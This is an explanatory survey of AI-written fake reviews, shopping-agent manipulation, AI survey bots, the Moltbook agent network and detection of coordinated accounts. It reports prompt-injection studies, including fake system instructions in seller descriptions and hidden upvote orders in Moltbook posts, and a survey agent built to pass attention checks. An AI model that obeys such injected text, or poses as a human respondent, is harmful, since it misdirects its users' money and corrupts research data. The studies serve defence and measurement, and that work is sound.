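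The effects were small but statistically significant. Relative to verified reviews, the average rating of unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars, the share with one star rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share with five stars fell by 0.46 points. Trustpilot received about 8,000 unverified reviews a day in these weeks, so a rise of 0.34 points would be about 27 extra one-star reviews a day across the site. The conversion is rough because the researchers averaged over companies and days rather than individual reviews.

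New models accounted for the change, while price cuts made little difference. This is plausible because AI text was already very cheap. The average Trustpilot review has 33 words, and in March 2023 OpenAI charged a fifth of a cent for roughly 750 words, so generating a review cost about a hundredth of a cent. A fraudster has no reason to write more reviews when that price halves, but may do so when the text becomes more convincing. Short bursts in which single companies received many reviews in a day also followed new models.

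Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies use AI mainly to attack competitors, but their data cannot show who wrote the extra reviews. Unhappy customers who started using chatbots to write complaints would produce the same pattern. The researchers had also expected AI to make reviews more alike, but they found no significant change in how similar the texts were in meaning. The total number of reviews didn't change significantly either.

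They call their result a lower bound on AI use because they can detect only changes around certain dates, and only among reviews that Trustpilot has not removed. Trustpilot reports removing about 6 per cent of reviews as fake. The bound holds only if AI wrote the additional one-star reviews. The control group may also contain more AI-written reviews than they assume, given how many AI-written reviews on Amazon came from verified buyers, although that would hide an effect more often than create one.

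AI-written reviews on Amazon were more positive than human ones, but Trustpilot reviews became harsher after better AI models were released. Both findings can be true because the Amazon figure covers all AI-written reviews on the front pages of successful products, where praise is common anyway, while the Trustpilot figure covers only the change in the week after a release. Trustpilot's filters may also catch fake praise more often than fake complaints, as the researchers note. Neither study gives the share of reviews that are fake.

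### Whether people and programs can recognise them

People can hardly tell AI-written reviews from real ones. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 50 reviews of household goods to 288 British adults. Half were real Amazon reviews, and ChatGPT o1 had written the rest, with instructions to imitate the length, tone and occasional mistakes of real ones. The participants judged 50.8 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

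Participants called 35.8 per cent of the AI-written reviews fake, but also 34.2 per cent of the real ones. A reader's suspicion is therefore almost no evidence that a review is AI-written. If 3 per cent of a shop's reviews are AI-written, 3.1 per cent of the reviews that readers call fake would be AI-written. The participants' average confidence was nevertheless 67 out of 100. Those who were more confident, or who knew language models well, were no more accurate than the others.

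The participants seem to have treated high praise as suspicious. The more stars a review gave, the more often they called it fake, whether it was real or not. They therefore caught many of the enthusiastic fakes but missed the critical ones. If shoppers in general reason this way, a business is less likely to be caught inventing complaints about a rival than inventing praise for itself, which fits the pattern that Lerman and colleagues saw on Trustpilot.

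Meng and colleagues gave the same 50 reviews to seven language models, including the one that had written the fakes. None got more than half right. On average they recognised only 9 per cent of the AI-written reviews, because most of them called nearly everything real. Grok-3 called all 50 real every time, so it scored exactly 50 per cent. The exact percentages mean little because there were only 25 fakes, all from one model and one set of instructions, but asking a chatbot whether a review was fake was clearly no help in early 2025.

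Programs trained to detect AI text do much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on texts including Amazon and restaurant reviews. Their university's summary, BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that Pangram made almost no errors, while open-source detectors wrongly labelled up to 78 per cent of human texts as AI. Two other commercial products, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, fell in between. According to The Decoder, they worked well on longer texts but poorly on very short ones, and they could miss AI text that had been altered by tools that make it sound more human. Pangram's error rates mostly stayed below 1 per cent even on short texts, although it missed 2 per cent of the restaurant reviews written by one of Google's models.

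These results are consistent with the failure of the seven chatbots, because a detector learns from many examples of human and AI text which small statistical differences matter, while a chatbot asked for its opinion relies on a general impression. But the detectors also had an easier task in one respect. The study with human judges used reviews made to look careless, and the real Amazon reviews in its sample averaged only 30 words, a length at which most detectors are weak. We don't know how well Pangram would do on those 25 fakes.

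Even a perfect detector of AI text would flag honest buyers who used a chatbot and miss paid reviewers who wrote every word themselves. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites are open to mass fraud unless they reliably verify purchases. Checking purchases is more relevant because it tests whether the reviewer had any experience of the product, although it cannot show that the opinion is the buyer's own.

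### Shopping agents and false credentials

Some buyers now let an AI agent compare offers and pay, so false praise has to influence the agent's choice. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft and Arizona State University, tests such praise in a simulated market where AI agents represent both customers and businesses. The customers' agents search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay for one. In the larger version, 100 customers choose among 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

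Each customer wants certain items and amenities, for instance a plate of flautas and outdoor seating. The benefit of a purchase is

U = V · F − P

where P is the price paid, V is what the customer's wish is worth in dollars, and F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer who finds the right restaurant at that price gains $20, and one who ends up in the wrong restaurant loses $20. A false claim that diverts the order can therefore turn a gain into a loss of the same size.

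To test whether customers' agents could be manipulated, the researchers changed how businesses described themselves. Some descriptions claimed awards the business had never won, such as a mention in the Michelin guide. Others claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and quoted invented praise, or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two more used prompt injection, in which text posing as a system instruction ordered the agents to choose the business or avoid its rivals.

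The models differed widely in how easily they were manipulated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to every tactic. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted false awards and invented praise, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more drastic of the two injected instructions. Injected instructions often made GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, send all of their payments to the dishonest business. The two small models also paid more to businesses with false awards or invented customers. Bansal and colleagues report most of these results in words and charts, with few exact figures.

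All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiment was also a rather mild test of fake reviews, because the invented praise appeared in the seller's own advertisement, where a careful buyer would discount it. Colluding accounts would post it under many names in the shop's review section and raise the average rating the shop displays. An agent that ignores a restaurant's boast about its 50,000 customers may still trust a rating of 4.8 stars from 3,000 reviews. The experiment didn't include a rating system, so it can't show whether the resistant models would trust fake ratings.

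Another result suggests that false accounts could profit by answering first, without making any false claims. Every model strongly preferred the first offer it received, accepting it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and market, and almost never accepting the third. Even in the market where GPT-4.1 compared offers most, it took the first in 60 per cent of cases and the third in 13 per cent. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, larger than that of any other factor they measured.

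A preference for the first seller to answer rewards a seller who appears under several names. If six equally fast sellers compete, each answers first a sixth of the time. If one of them opens four more shops under other names, there are ten shops, and half of the time the first answer will come from one of its five. The researchers didn't test such a seller, but the advantage would follow from the preference they found.

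More choice also made the agents' purchases worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of the three best matches, the customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and the longer list apparently led them to pick worse ones. An operator who fills a market with fake shops might therefore harm buyers, and rivals whose good offers go unnoticed, even if nobody buys from those shops. A platform that hides bad listings would prevent much of this harm.

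### Survey answers

Some people click through paid surveys without reading them, so pollsters add attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, and discard respondents who fail. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent to test whether these checks also keep out language models. He described it in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (PNAS, November 2025).

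The agent receives a persona with an age, an education, a home and political views, and it keeps its previous answers in memory. The language model answers each question as such a person plausibly would, so a respondent who claims to have no children doesn't later mention a daughter. It matches the style of written answers to the persona's education. It also detects trick questions that a language model can answer but most people cannot, and responds that it can't answer them.

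The agent passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. These checks test whether a respondent reads carefully, which a language model does better than most people. Harder instructions would exclude tired people before they excluded the agent.

An answer cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that in seven national polls from the 2024 US presidential campaign, between 10 and 52 false answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. So few were needed because the race was close. An operator can reverse a lead with one more false answer than the number of respondents separating the candidates.

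Suppose 510 of 1,000 respondents prefer candidate A and 490 prefer candidate B. If an operator adds 21 answers for B, B leads 511 to 510. At five cents each, those answers cost $1.05. If the pollster stops at exactly 1,000 answers, the false ones replace genuine ones, and 20 are enough on average. Weighting can lower the number further, because pollsters give extra weight to groups that are underrepresented in their sample. If the false respondents all claim to belong to a group whose answers count double, 11 are enough.

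A lead of 20 respondents in 1,000 means little, because in a sample of this size chance alone can easily shift the gap between two candidates by six percentage points in either direction. The 21 false answers would change the headline, but a reader who considers the margin of error would call the race a tie both before and after. To give B a lead that chance could not readily explain, the operator would need about 85 false answers among 1,085. These would still cost only $4.25, but they would make up 8 per cent of the sample, and the operator would have to get 85 fake respondents past the polling firm's registration.

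The agent can push a poll in a chosen direction when its instructions tell it to. It can also guess what a researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which could make a false hypothesis look confirmed. Someone who only wants the fees has no reason to favour either side, but their agent's answers can still distort the result. If a share ε of the answers comes from programs that split evenly between two options, a true gap of d shrinks to (1 − ε)d. If 20 per cent of answers came from such programs, a real difference of ten points would look like eight, and a small real effect might go undetected.

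Westwood's experiment shows that such respondents are possible and cheap, but not how many of them already answer surveys. Their operators would profit from any survey that pays more than five cents, so the incentive exists. As with Smith's bots, the hard part is getting many accounts that look like different people. A panel recruited from a list of home addresses is harder to enter in bulk than one that anyone can join online.

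## Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Moltbook is a discussion site, modelled on Reddit, where only AI agents may post, comment and vote while people watch. Matt Schlicht, who runs the shopping start-up Octane AI, opened it in late January 2026. He built it in a weekend by prompting an AI to write the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops*.

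Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion called "Crustafarianism", declared humanity obsolete and begun to invent a secret language. If they did this by themselves, Moltbook would be a large real-world example of agents organising without human direction. Much of the research on the site is therefore about how many agents there were and whether they or their owners decided what to post.

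### How agents join and post

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that works on the user's own computer. The user tells the agent to read an instruction file from Moltbook, and the agent registers itself. It receives a key, which works like a password, and a link that the user can follow to claim the account by confirming an email address and posting a code on X.

OpenClaw then wakes the agent at regular intervals, a cycle known as the "heartbeat". Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. It reads the feed, may comment on a post or write its own, and then stops until the next heartbeat. The interval was at least four hours until 5 February, when Moltbook shortened it to 30 minutes.

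An agent's owner writes the file that sets its personality and interests, and can order it to publish a particular text. The owner can also bypass the agent and post directly to Moltbook with the agent's key. Readers of the site see the same kind of post in every case.

### Registered agents and their owners

Moltbook soon claimed 1.5 million agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and that the records showed about 17,000 human owners behind these agents. That is an average of 88 agents per owner, though the number varied widely. Nothing limited the number of registrations, so a short program could create accounts in bulk. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, citing the BBC, reports that one researcher found about 500,000 accounts that seemed to come from a single address.

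Most registered agents also did nothing visible. Li collected posts and comments from the first two weeks and found 55,932 active accounts, less than 4 per cent of the number Moltbook claimed.

A later study seems to contradict the idea of mass ownership. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, all but eight of which controlled a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But the study counted what Douceur calls identities rather than entities, since one person can open many X accounts. Some people appear to have done so. The accounts had a median of zero followers, and 71 per cent had neither a picture of their own nor a description. Li found that 6.7 per cent of owners' X names consisted of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automatic registration.

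### Telling agents from people by their timing

Ning Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to separate autonomous agents from human-directed ones by the timing of their posts. An agent that runs on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, but a person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which makes the intervals uneven. Li measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap.

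Suppose an account leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts. The mean is 4 hours, and the gaps differ from it by 0, 0, 1 and −1. The average squared difference is 0.5, so the standard deviation is √0.5, or 0.71 hours, and the coefficient of variation is 0.71/4 = 0.18. Another account leaves gaps of 0.1, 12, 0.4 and 3.5 hours. Its mean is also 4 hours, but the average squared difference is 23.1, the standard deviation is 4.81 hours, and the coefficient is 1.20. Both accounts posted five times in 16 hours, so their post counts are the same even though their timing differs.

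Li classed accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Posting at random times gives a coefficient of about 1, so the accounts classed as human-influenced are those whose posts are more bunched than random.

The results were:

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
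| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These percentages cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. The other 82 per cent of accounts posted too little for the test.

Li also found the first account to write about each of six topics that had made the site famous. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous, and Li concludes that people were behind most of the sensational content. The evidence for this is thin, because only four of the six accounts had posted enough to be timed, and four accounts picked at random from the table would have a 51 per cent chance (0.847⁴) of including no autonomous ones.

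Li's other evidence is that the topics became rarer after a shutdown of the site in early February, which forced owners to reconnect their agents. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of the total. But posts in which agents wrote about "my human", a phrase Li attributes to Moltbook's own instruction file, also fell, from 17.2 to 4.4 per cent. That drop was steeper than those for consciousness, Crustafarianism or cryptocurrency. So a topic can fade for reasons other than the absence of a human promoter, such as loss of novelty.

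Some of the famous content came from people. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

### Does the timing test work?

Nobody has a list of which posts people prompted, so Li had to check the timing test indirectly. Li compared timing with the content of the posts, such as advertising or exaggerated talk about being an AI, and separately with features of the owner's X account. Neither comparison showed an association. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 in both. Li takes this to mean that the signals capture different sides of human involvement, but the result would look the same if timing did not measure human involvement at all.

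Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown. After the open database was discovered, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's key. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concludes that human-run accounts returned first, as one would expect if irregular timing indicates human control. Li does not explain why the overall figure is 36.9 per cent here but 54.8 per cent in the main results.

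It is also unclear what the shutdown should have shown. Elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that scheduled agents resumed first because they needed no new set-up. But if Moltbook cancelled every key, an agent of either kind could return only after its owner reconnected it. An early return would then show that the owner was paying attention, not that the owner wrote the posts.

The shutdown may even have created the irregularity that Li uses as a sign of human control. An account that posted before and after it has one very long gap. Li describes removing gaps of less than one second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. For an agent with k equal gaps and one gap r times as long, the coefficient of variation is

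(r − 1)√k / (k + r)

For ten gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours, k is 10 and r is 11, so the coefficient is 10 × 3.16/21, or about 1.5. A perfectly regular agent would therefore count as human-influenced. Even an agent that posted every four hours for the whole two weeks of the study, except during the shutdown, would have about 73 regular gaps and a coefficient of 1.02, still just above Li's limit.

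If Li left this gap in, the comparison after the restart is partly circular. The first accounts to return would mostly be older ones with the long gap, while the overall figure includes many newer accounts without it, so the older accounts would look more irregular even if every agent kept to its schedule. The error cannot affect all of Li's results, however, because about two-thirds of the 55,932 accounts first posted after the initial ten-day period and never had the gap.

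The shutdown is poorly documented. In the methods section, Li dates it from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours rather than 44. A start on 1 February, the date given in the introduction, would fit 44 hours. But Li counts 101 comments by four busy accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline whichever start date is right, and Zerhoudi and colleagues see a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February, so the site may have stayed partly available. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

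Agents can also post irregularly without any shutdown or human prompt. The shorter heartbeat introduced on 5 February fell within Li's two weeks, so an agent that followed its instructions would have switched from long gaps to short ones. Agents also decide at each heartbeat whether to post. If an agent posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before, its coefficient is √(1 − p). It would fall below 0.5 only if the agent posted at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats. The effect of each pattern on an agent that nobody prompts is as follows:

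| Posting pattern | Coefficient | Class in Li's test |
|---|---|---|
| Ten gaps of 4 hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| The same, plus one gap of 44 hours | 1.51 | Human-influenced |
| The same, plus one gap of 68 hours | 1.87 | Human-influenced |
| Ten gaps of 4 hours, then forty of 30 minutes | 1.17 | Human-influenced |
| A heartbeat every 4 hours, with a post at half of them | 0.71 | Unclear |

Data from the site confirm that automated accounts can act at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest accounts that were still active in early March. The coefficient of variation was above 0.7 for 99 of them, yet most of their actions followed one another within minutes or seconds. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. These figures include comments, whereas Li counted only posts, so they do not directly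 measure the error in Li's results, but they show that software often works in bursts.

A low coefficient is better evidence, but it shows only that an account followed some timetable. The accounts that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, while an agent that posts once every four-hour heartbeat can post only six times. Many of them must have followed a different schedule, perhaps a shorter heartbeat or a script that their owner wrote. An owner could also choose every text and have a program publish it at regular times. The true share of agents that acted on their own could therefore be higher or lower than the figure of 15.3 per cent.

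### Floods of comments and posts

The clearest cases of coordination on Moltbook involved a few very active accounts. Four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399, or 32 per cent, of the 405,707 comments that Li collected from the first ten days. Nearly all the comments that Li could date appeared on 5 February. The share depends on the period. Users posted about 3.86 million comments in the first two weeks, and the four accounts' 131,399 are 3.4 per cent of those.

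When two or more of the four accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person ran all four with a script. Their texts were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which could mean that there were several operators or that one operator deliberately varied the wording. Either way, the timing revealed coordination that the texts did not.

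The four accounts mostly chose new posts with fewer than ten upvotes and commented after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 2.4 hours for other accounts. Early comments are more likely to be seen, so the accounts may have been trying to gain visibility. After 5 February they were almost inactive. Li attributes this in the abstract to an intervention by the platform, but the paper does not describe one.

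In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) examined 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first two and a half weeks and found that 4,999 of them appeared in a single minute on 31 January. Those posts carried the slogan "Karma for Karma", an offer to trade votes, and were part of a campaign by two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman. 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both. At the time, Moltbook had not introduced its "reverse CAPTCHA", a puzzle meant to be easy for an AI and hard for a person.

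Li's data includes posts with the same slogan, and the timing test classifies their authors as very irregular and therefore human-influenced. A person started the flood, but nobody typed or prompted 83 posts a second. So "human-influenced" can mean a script that ran without an AI agent, an agent that carried out a single order, or an owner who wrote every word.

The same two accounts published another 1,884 posts with hidden text that imitated system instructions and ordered other agents to upvote and follow them. If this worked, the votes would come from agents with unrelated owners, so a search for accounts with a common operator would miss them. 10a Labs did not measure how many agents obeyed.

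### An experiment with planted votes

Two researchers at the security company Zenity Labs, Stav Cohen and Joao Donato, tested whether they could get agents on Moltbook to act. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* reports that they created several accounts, although the site allowed only one agent per person. They wrote posts that varied in wording and linked to their own website, then used their accounts to upvote the posts and make them visible.

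Within a week, more than 1,000 agent endpoints in over 70 countries had visited the website a total of more than 1,600 times. Other agents then began to publish variations of the posts on their own. The researchers' website recorded only visits, but an attacker could have put harmful instructions there.

In separate laboratory tests with GPT-5.2 and two Claude models, crude hidden instructions mostly failed. Posts that told a story about agents' own settings and ended in a question succeeded much more often. An agent may reject an order but still follow a link because it seems relevant to its work.

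Unlike the simulations of fraud and elections, this experiment took place on a live site with agents that belonged to strangers. It shows that a small group of accounts could reach many agents, but not how much the planted votes helped, because The Decoder reports no comparison with posts without them. Moltbook's ranking may also have made planted votes more or less useful than on other sites. Cohen and Donato found posts that stayed at the top of its "hot" feed for more than 17 days, while under Reddit's formula, newer posts would have displaced them much sooner on a busy site.

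### How little the agents talked to one another

Moltbook had little back-and-forth discussion despite its large number of comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. About 60 per cent of posts received no comment. In 86 per cent of the threads that had comments, no comment received a reply, and 91 per cent of authors never commented under their own posts.

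Reciprocity was also low. When agent A commented on a post by agent B, B commented on one of A's posts in only 3.3 per cent of cases. Li found 1.1 per cent in a smaller sample. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite rates of 22 to 60 per cent for human platforms, though these figures are based on other kinds of links, such as follows on Twitter.

The comments often had little to do with the posts. A program trained on human debates to recognise arguments found no argumentative connection in 65 per cent of the message pairs it examined, and outright disagreement in 0.01 per cent. Friendly or joking replies also lack an argumentative connection, so the 65 per cent probably includes some real responses. The near absence of disagreement is harder to explain, unless the program failed to recognise how agents disagree.

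Votes carried even less information. Ninety-seven per cent of comments received no upvotes, and the length of a post barely predicted how many it would get. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the heartbeat checklist, which told agents to comment but did not make voting a separate step. General advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect. The Zenity researchers also found that the vote counter cancelled upvotes when a new vote came in. A post could therefore have thousands of comments and almost no votes without anyone manipulating it.

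Changes to the site's rules had much larger effects than anything the agents wrote to one another. On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and the average number of actions on an agent's first day fell from 33 to 4. After the heartbeat became more frequent, the share of posts with any comment fell from 90 to 32 per cent because the number of posts grew faster than the number of comments. Many new agents joined at the same time, so the rule changes may not fully explain either change.

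Lack of conversation doesn't rule out collusion, since coordination can be tacit, as it probably was in the simulated election. But the campaign agents there all promoted the same candidate, while most agents on Moltbook had no common goal beyond the checklist. When thousands of them commented on the same post, they were most likely following instructions in the same file to read the same feed. Shared instructions like these can make agents' behaviour correlated without any coordination between them. All the deliberate coordination that researchers have identified on the site came from a few accounts that people probably ran with scripts.

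### The site under Meta

Moltbook fixed the open database, and later in February it began requiring agents to solve a mathematical puzzle before a post became public. In the following week, the number of posts per day rose from about 12,000 to 32,000, and the share that the site flagged as spam rose from 8 to 16 per cent, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. Moltbook had relaxed its advice on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase, but it did not prevent it. Because any language model can solve the puzzle, it does not stop one person from running many accounts.

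Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying the site for an undisclosed price. Associated Press' *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026) reported that Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, would join the company. The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* quotes Vishal Shah, a Meta executive, praising Moltbook for creating a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". But on 1 October 2026, only 214,000 of the 2.92 million agents listed on the site, or 7.3 per cent, had a verified owner, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) ("Who decides what AI publishes?").

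By 9 March, 93 per cent of the Moltbook accounts that had acted at least five times had been silent for more than two days. The site still runs, but a few accounts now dominate it. In a sample of 24,538 posts, Exame found that the ten most active accounts had written 52 per cent of those from June to September, compared with 6 per cent during the first wave of publicity.

The subjects of posts have also changed. The share of posts in Exame's sample that mentioned Crustafarianism fell from 16.7 to 0.7 per cent, while the share about building and running agents rose from 15.7 to 27.6 per cent. The most popular posts of September dealt with practical problems, such as tool requests that stay in a queue after an agent has lost permission to make them. The early figure for Crustafarianism is more than thirty times the 0.5 per cent that Li found before the shutdown, so the sample probably contains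 an unusually large share of popular early posts. The concentration of recent activity may also differ somewhat between the sample and the whole site.

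## Detecting coordination from shared actions

The four accounts that flooded Moltbook with comments were linked by their timing rather than their wording. Methods that compare actions look for accounts whose choices of posts, links or posting times overlap more than independent users' choices would. They usually produce a co-action network, a graph that connects accounts that repeatedly act on the same items.

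### From shared items to clusters

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe a general procedure that much later work follows. It needs no examples of known bots, because it assumes only that genuine users act somewhat independently. An investigator works through six steps:

1. Choose an action that would be suspicious if the same accounts kept doing it together, such as retweeting the same posts.
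2. Leave out accounts with too little activity to judge, and build a table with a row for each account and a column for each item. Each cell holds the number of times the account acted on the item.
3. Give rare items more weight than popular ones.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Keep only the unusually strong links.
6. Find clusters in the remaining network and read what their members posted.

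The weighting in step 3 matters because two accounts that share a famous post may have nothing else in common, while two that share an obscure one may be connected. The usual weights, called TF-IDF, come from text search. In the version that Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) use in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, an item j that n_j of N accounts have shared gets the weight

idf_j = ln(1 + N/n_j)

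If account a shared the item c_aj times, its cell becomes x_aj = c_aj · idf_j. The similarity of accounts a and b is the cosine of the angle between their rows:

s_ab = Σ x_aj x_bj / (√Σ x_aj² · √Σ x_bj²)

The sums run over all items. The result is 0 if the accounts have no item in common and 1 if their rows have the same proportions.

Suppose three accounts, A, B and C, belong to a population of 1,000 and have each shared three posts:

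| Post | Accounts that shared it | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 500 | 1.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W | 500 | 1.10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X | 10 | 4.62 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 10 | 4.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 10 | 4.62 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A has two posts in common with B and two with C, so without weights both similarities are 2/3, or 0.67. With weights, the similarity of A and B is (1.10² + 4.62²)/(4.87 × 6.62) = 0.70, because both shared the rare post X. The similarity of A and C falls to 0.10, because half the population shared each of the posts they have in common. For B and C it is 0.04. A cut-off between 0.10 and 0.70 would keep only the link between A and B.

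Pacheco and colleagues applied these steps to tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation that disinformation campaigns targeted during the Syrian civil war. They left out accounts with fewer than ten retweets, kept the strongest 0.5 per cent of links and treated every set of connected accounts as a group. One group amplified messages supporting the White Helmets, and another amplified messages against them. The researchers also applied the steps to other actions, and found accounts that posted the same images, used the same hashtags in the same order, took turns using one account name, or tweeted about a cryptocurrency in the same half-hours.

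*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a related approach, which infers links from criteria specific to each coordination strategy. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) uses a different cut-off. It keeps the accounts with the highest eigenvector centrality, a measure that is high for accounts with strong links to other central accounts. Among accounts that promoted the same web domains, this left a cluster of 16 that were all linked to one another.

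Keeping a fixed percentage of the links between accounts always leaves some, even if every account is independent. Pacheco and colleagues therefore recommended reading the posts in each cluster and left a statistical test for later work.

### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose there are 10,000 equally popular posts and each account shares 20 of them at random. Two accounts will have an average of 20 × 20/10,000 = 0.04 posts in common, and the probability that they have five or more in common is about 3 in ten billion. Such overlaps can still occur by chance among many accounts. For example, 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs, so one or two pairs should have five or more posts in common. If each account instead has a 0.2 per cent chance of sharing each post, 20 is only the average and some accounts share more. The probability rises to about 8 in ten billion, and about four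 pairs should have five or more posts in common by chance.

Viral posts make coincidences far more common. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 posts are viral, and each account takes ten of its 20 posts from these and ten from the rest. Two accounts now have about one post in common on average, and about one pair in 1,300 has five or more. Among 100,000 accounts, that is more than 3.5 million pairs. Requiring six posts in common would eliminate almost all chance pairs in the first example, but would still leave about 190,000 in the second.

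When items differ in popularity, the expected number that accounts a and b have in common is

Σ p_aj p_bj

where p_aj is the probability that account a shares item j. *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers* (2023) and *Sustainable Development Goals as unifying narratives in large UK firms' Twitter discussions* (2022) use these products to calculate how likely any given overlap is. Both also control the "false discovery rate", the expected share of false links among those the researcher keeps. At a rate of 5 per cent, no more than about ten of 200 links should be accidental.

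Silva and colleagues, whose team includes two of the researchers behind the original procedure, added the missing test in 2026. They imagine a list with one line for every act of sharing, giving the account and the item. Shuffling the items while leaving the accounts in place keeps each account's activity and each item's popularity, but breaks any connection between accounts. Since a full shuffle for every test would take too long, they approximate it by drawing items at random from the list. If β of B random draws give a similarity at least as high as the real one, the pair's p-value is

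p = (1 + β)/(1 + B)

A low p-value means that chance would rarely produce a similarity that high. The test can reverse a conclusion based on similarity alone. In data on an influence operation from Cuba, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, but p was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair. Very active accounts use most of the popular hashtags, so they resemble one another by chance. The median similarity expected by chance was about 0.2 for two accounts with ten hashtag uses each and above 0.9 for two with 500 uses each.

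Silva and colleagues then multiply the p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, and multiply the results again across all of an account's partners. This combines weak signs of coordination, but it also makes accounts with many partners look more suspicious, because every additional factor below 1 lowers the product. Twenty partners with an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 each give a product of about 1 in a million, which is lower than the roughly 1 in 100,000 from a single partner with the lowest p-value the method can produce. The researchers therefore use the products only to rank accounts, not as probabilities, and they do not correct for the number of pairs.

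The rankings were tested on nine influence operations that Twitter had identified. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen account from the operation ranks above a randomly chosen organic one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where organic accounts looked more coordinated than the operation's accounts. The average covers only accounts with enough activity to test, which leaves out half of the operations' 9,822 accounts.

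### Timing, group size and dense clusters

Two accounts that share the same posts may be fans of the same team, but if they also share them at nearly the same moment every time, a common operator is more likely. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, test whether accounts that act on the same items do so closer together than chance would explain. Their results depend heavily on what they count as chance. They tried four definitions on 26 influence operations and seven kinds of action, and measured how well the groups they found matched the known accounts with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls with every false alarm or missed account:

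| When an independent account might have acted | Cases in which detection should be easy | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At any time while that kind of action occurs in the data | 84% | 0.36 |
| At any time in the account's own active period | 81% | 0.40 |
| On the same days, at the account's usual hours | 54% | 0.24 |
| At times when any account acted on the same item | 36% | 0.18 |

The last definition accounts for viral posts, so it should produce the fewest false alarms from breaking news. But it also missed much of the real coordination, partly because many items in the data were shared by only two accounts. If each account shared the item once, the test can draw only from those two times, so no pattern can look unusual.

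The simplest definitions were best at finding the operations, but they also made organic accounts look synchronised. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the data make these definitions look better than they are. The comparison accounts came from searches for the operations' hashtags and dates, with at most 100 posts from each account on those dates, so their timing may differ from the operations' for reasons unrelated to coordination. Twitter may also have missed operations that imitated normal timing well, which would have kept them out of the data.

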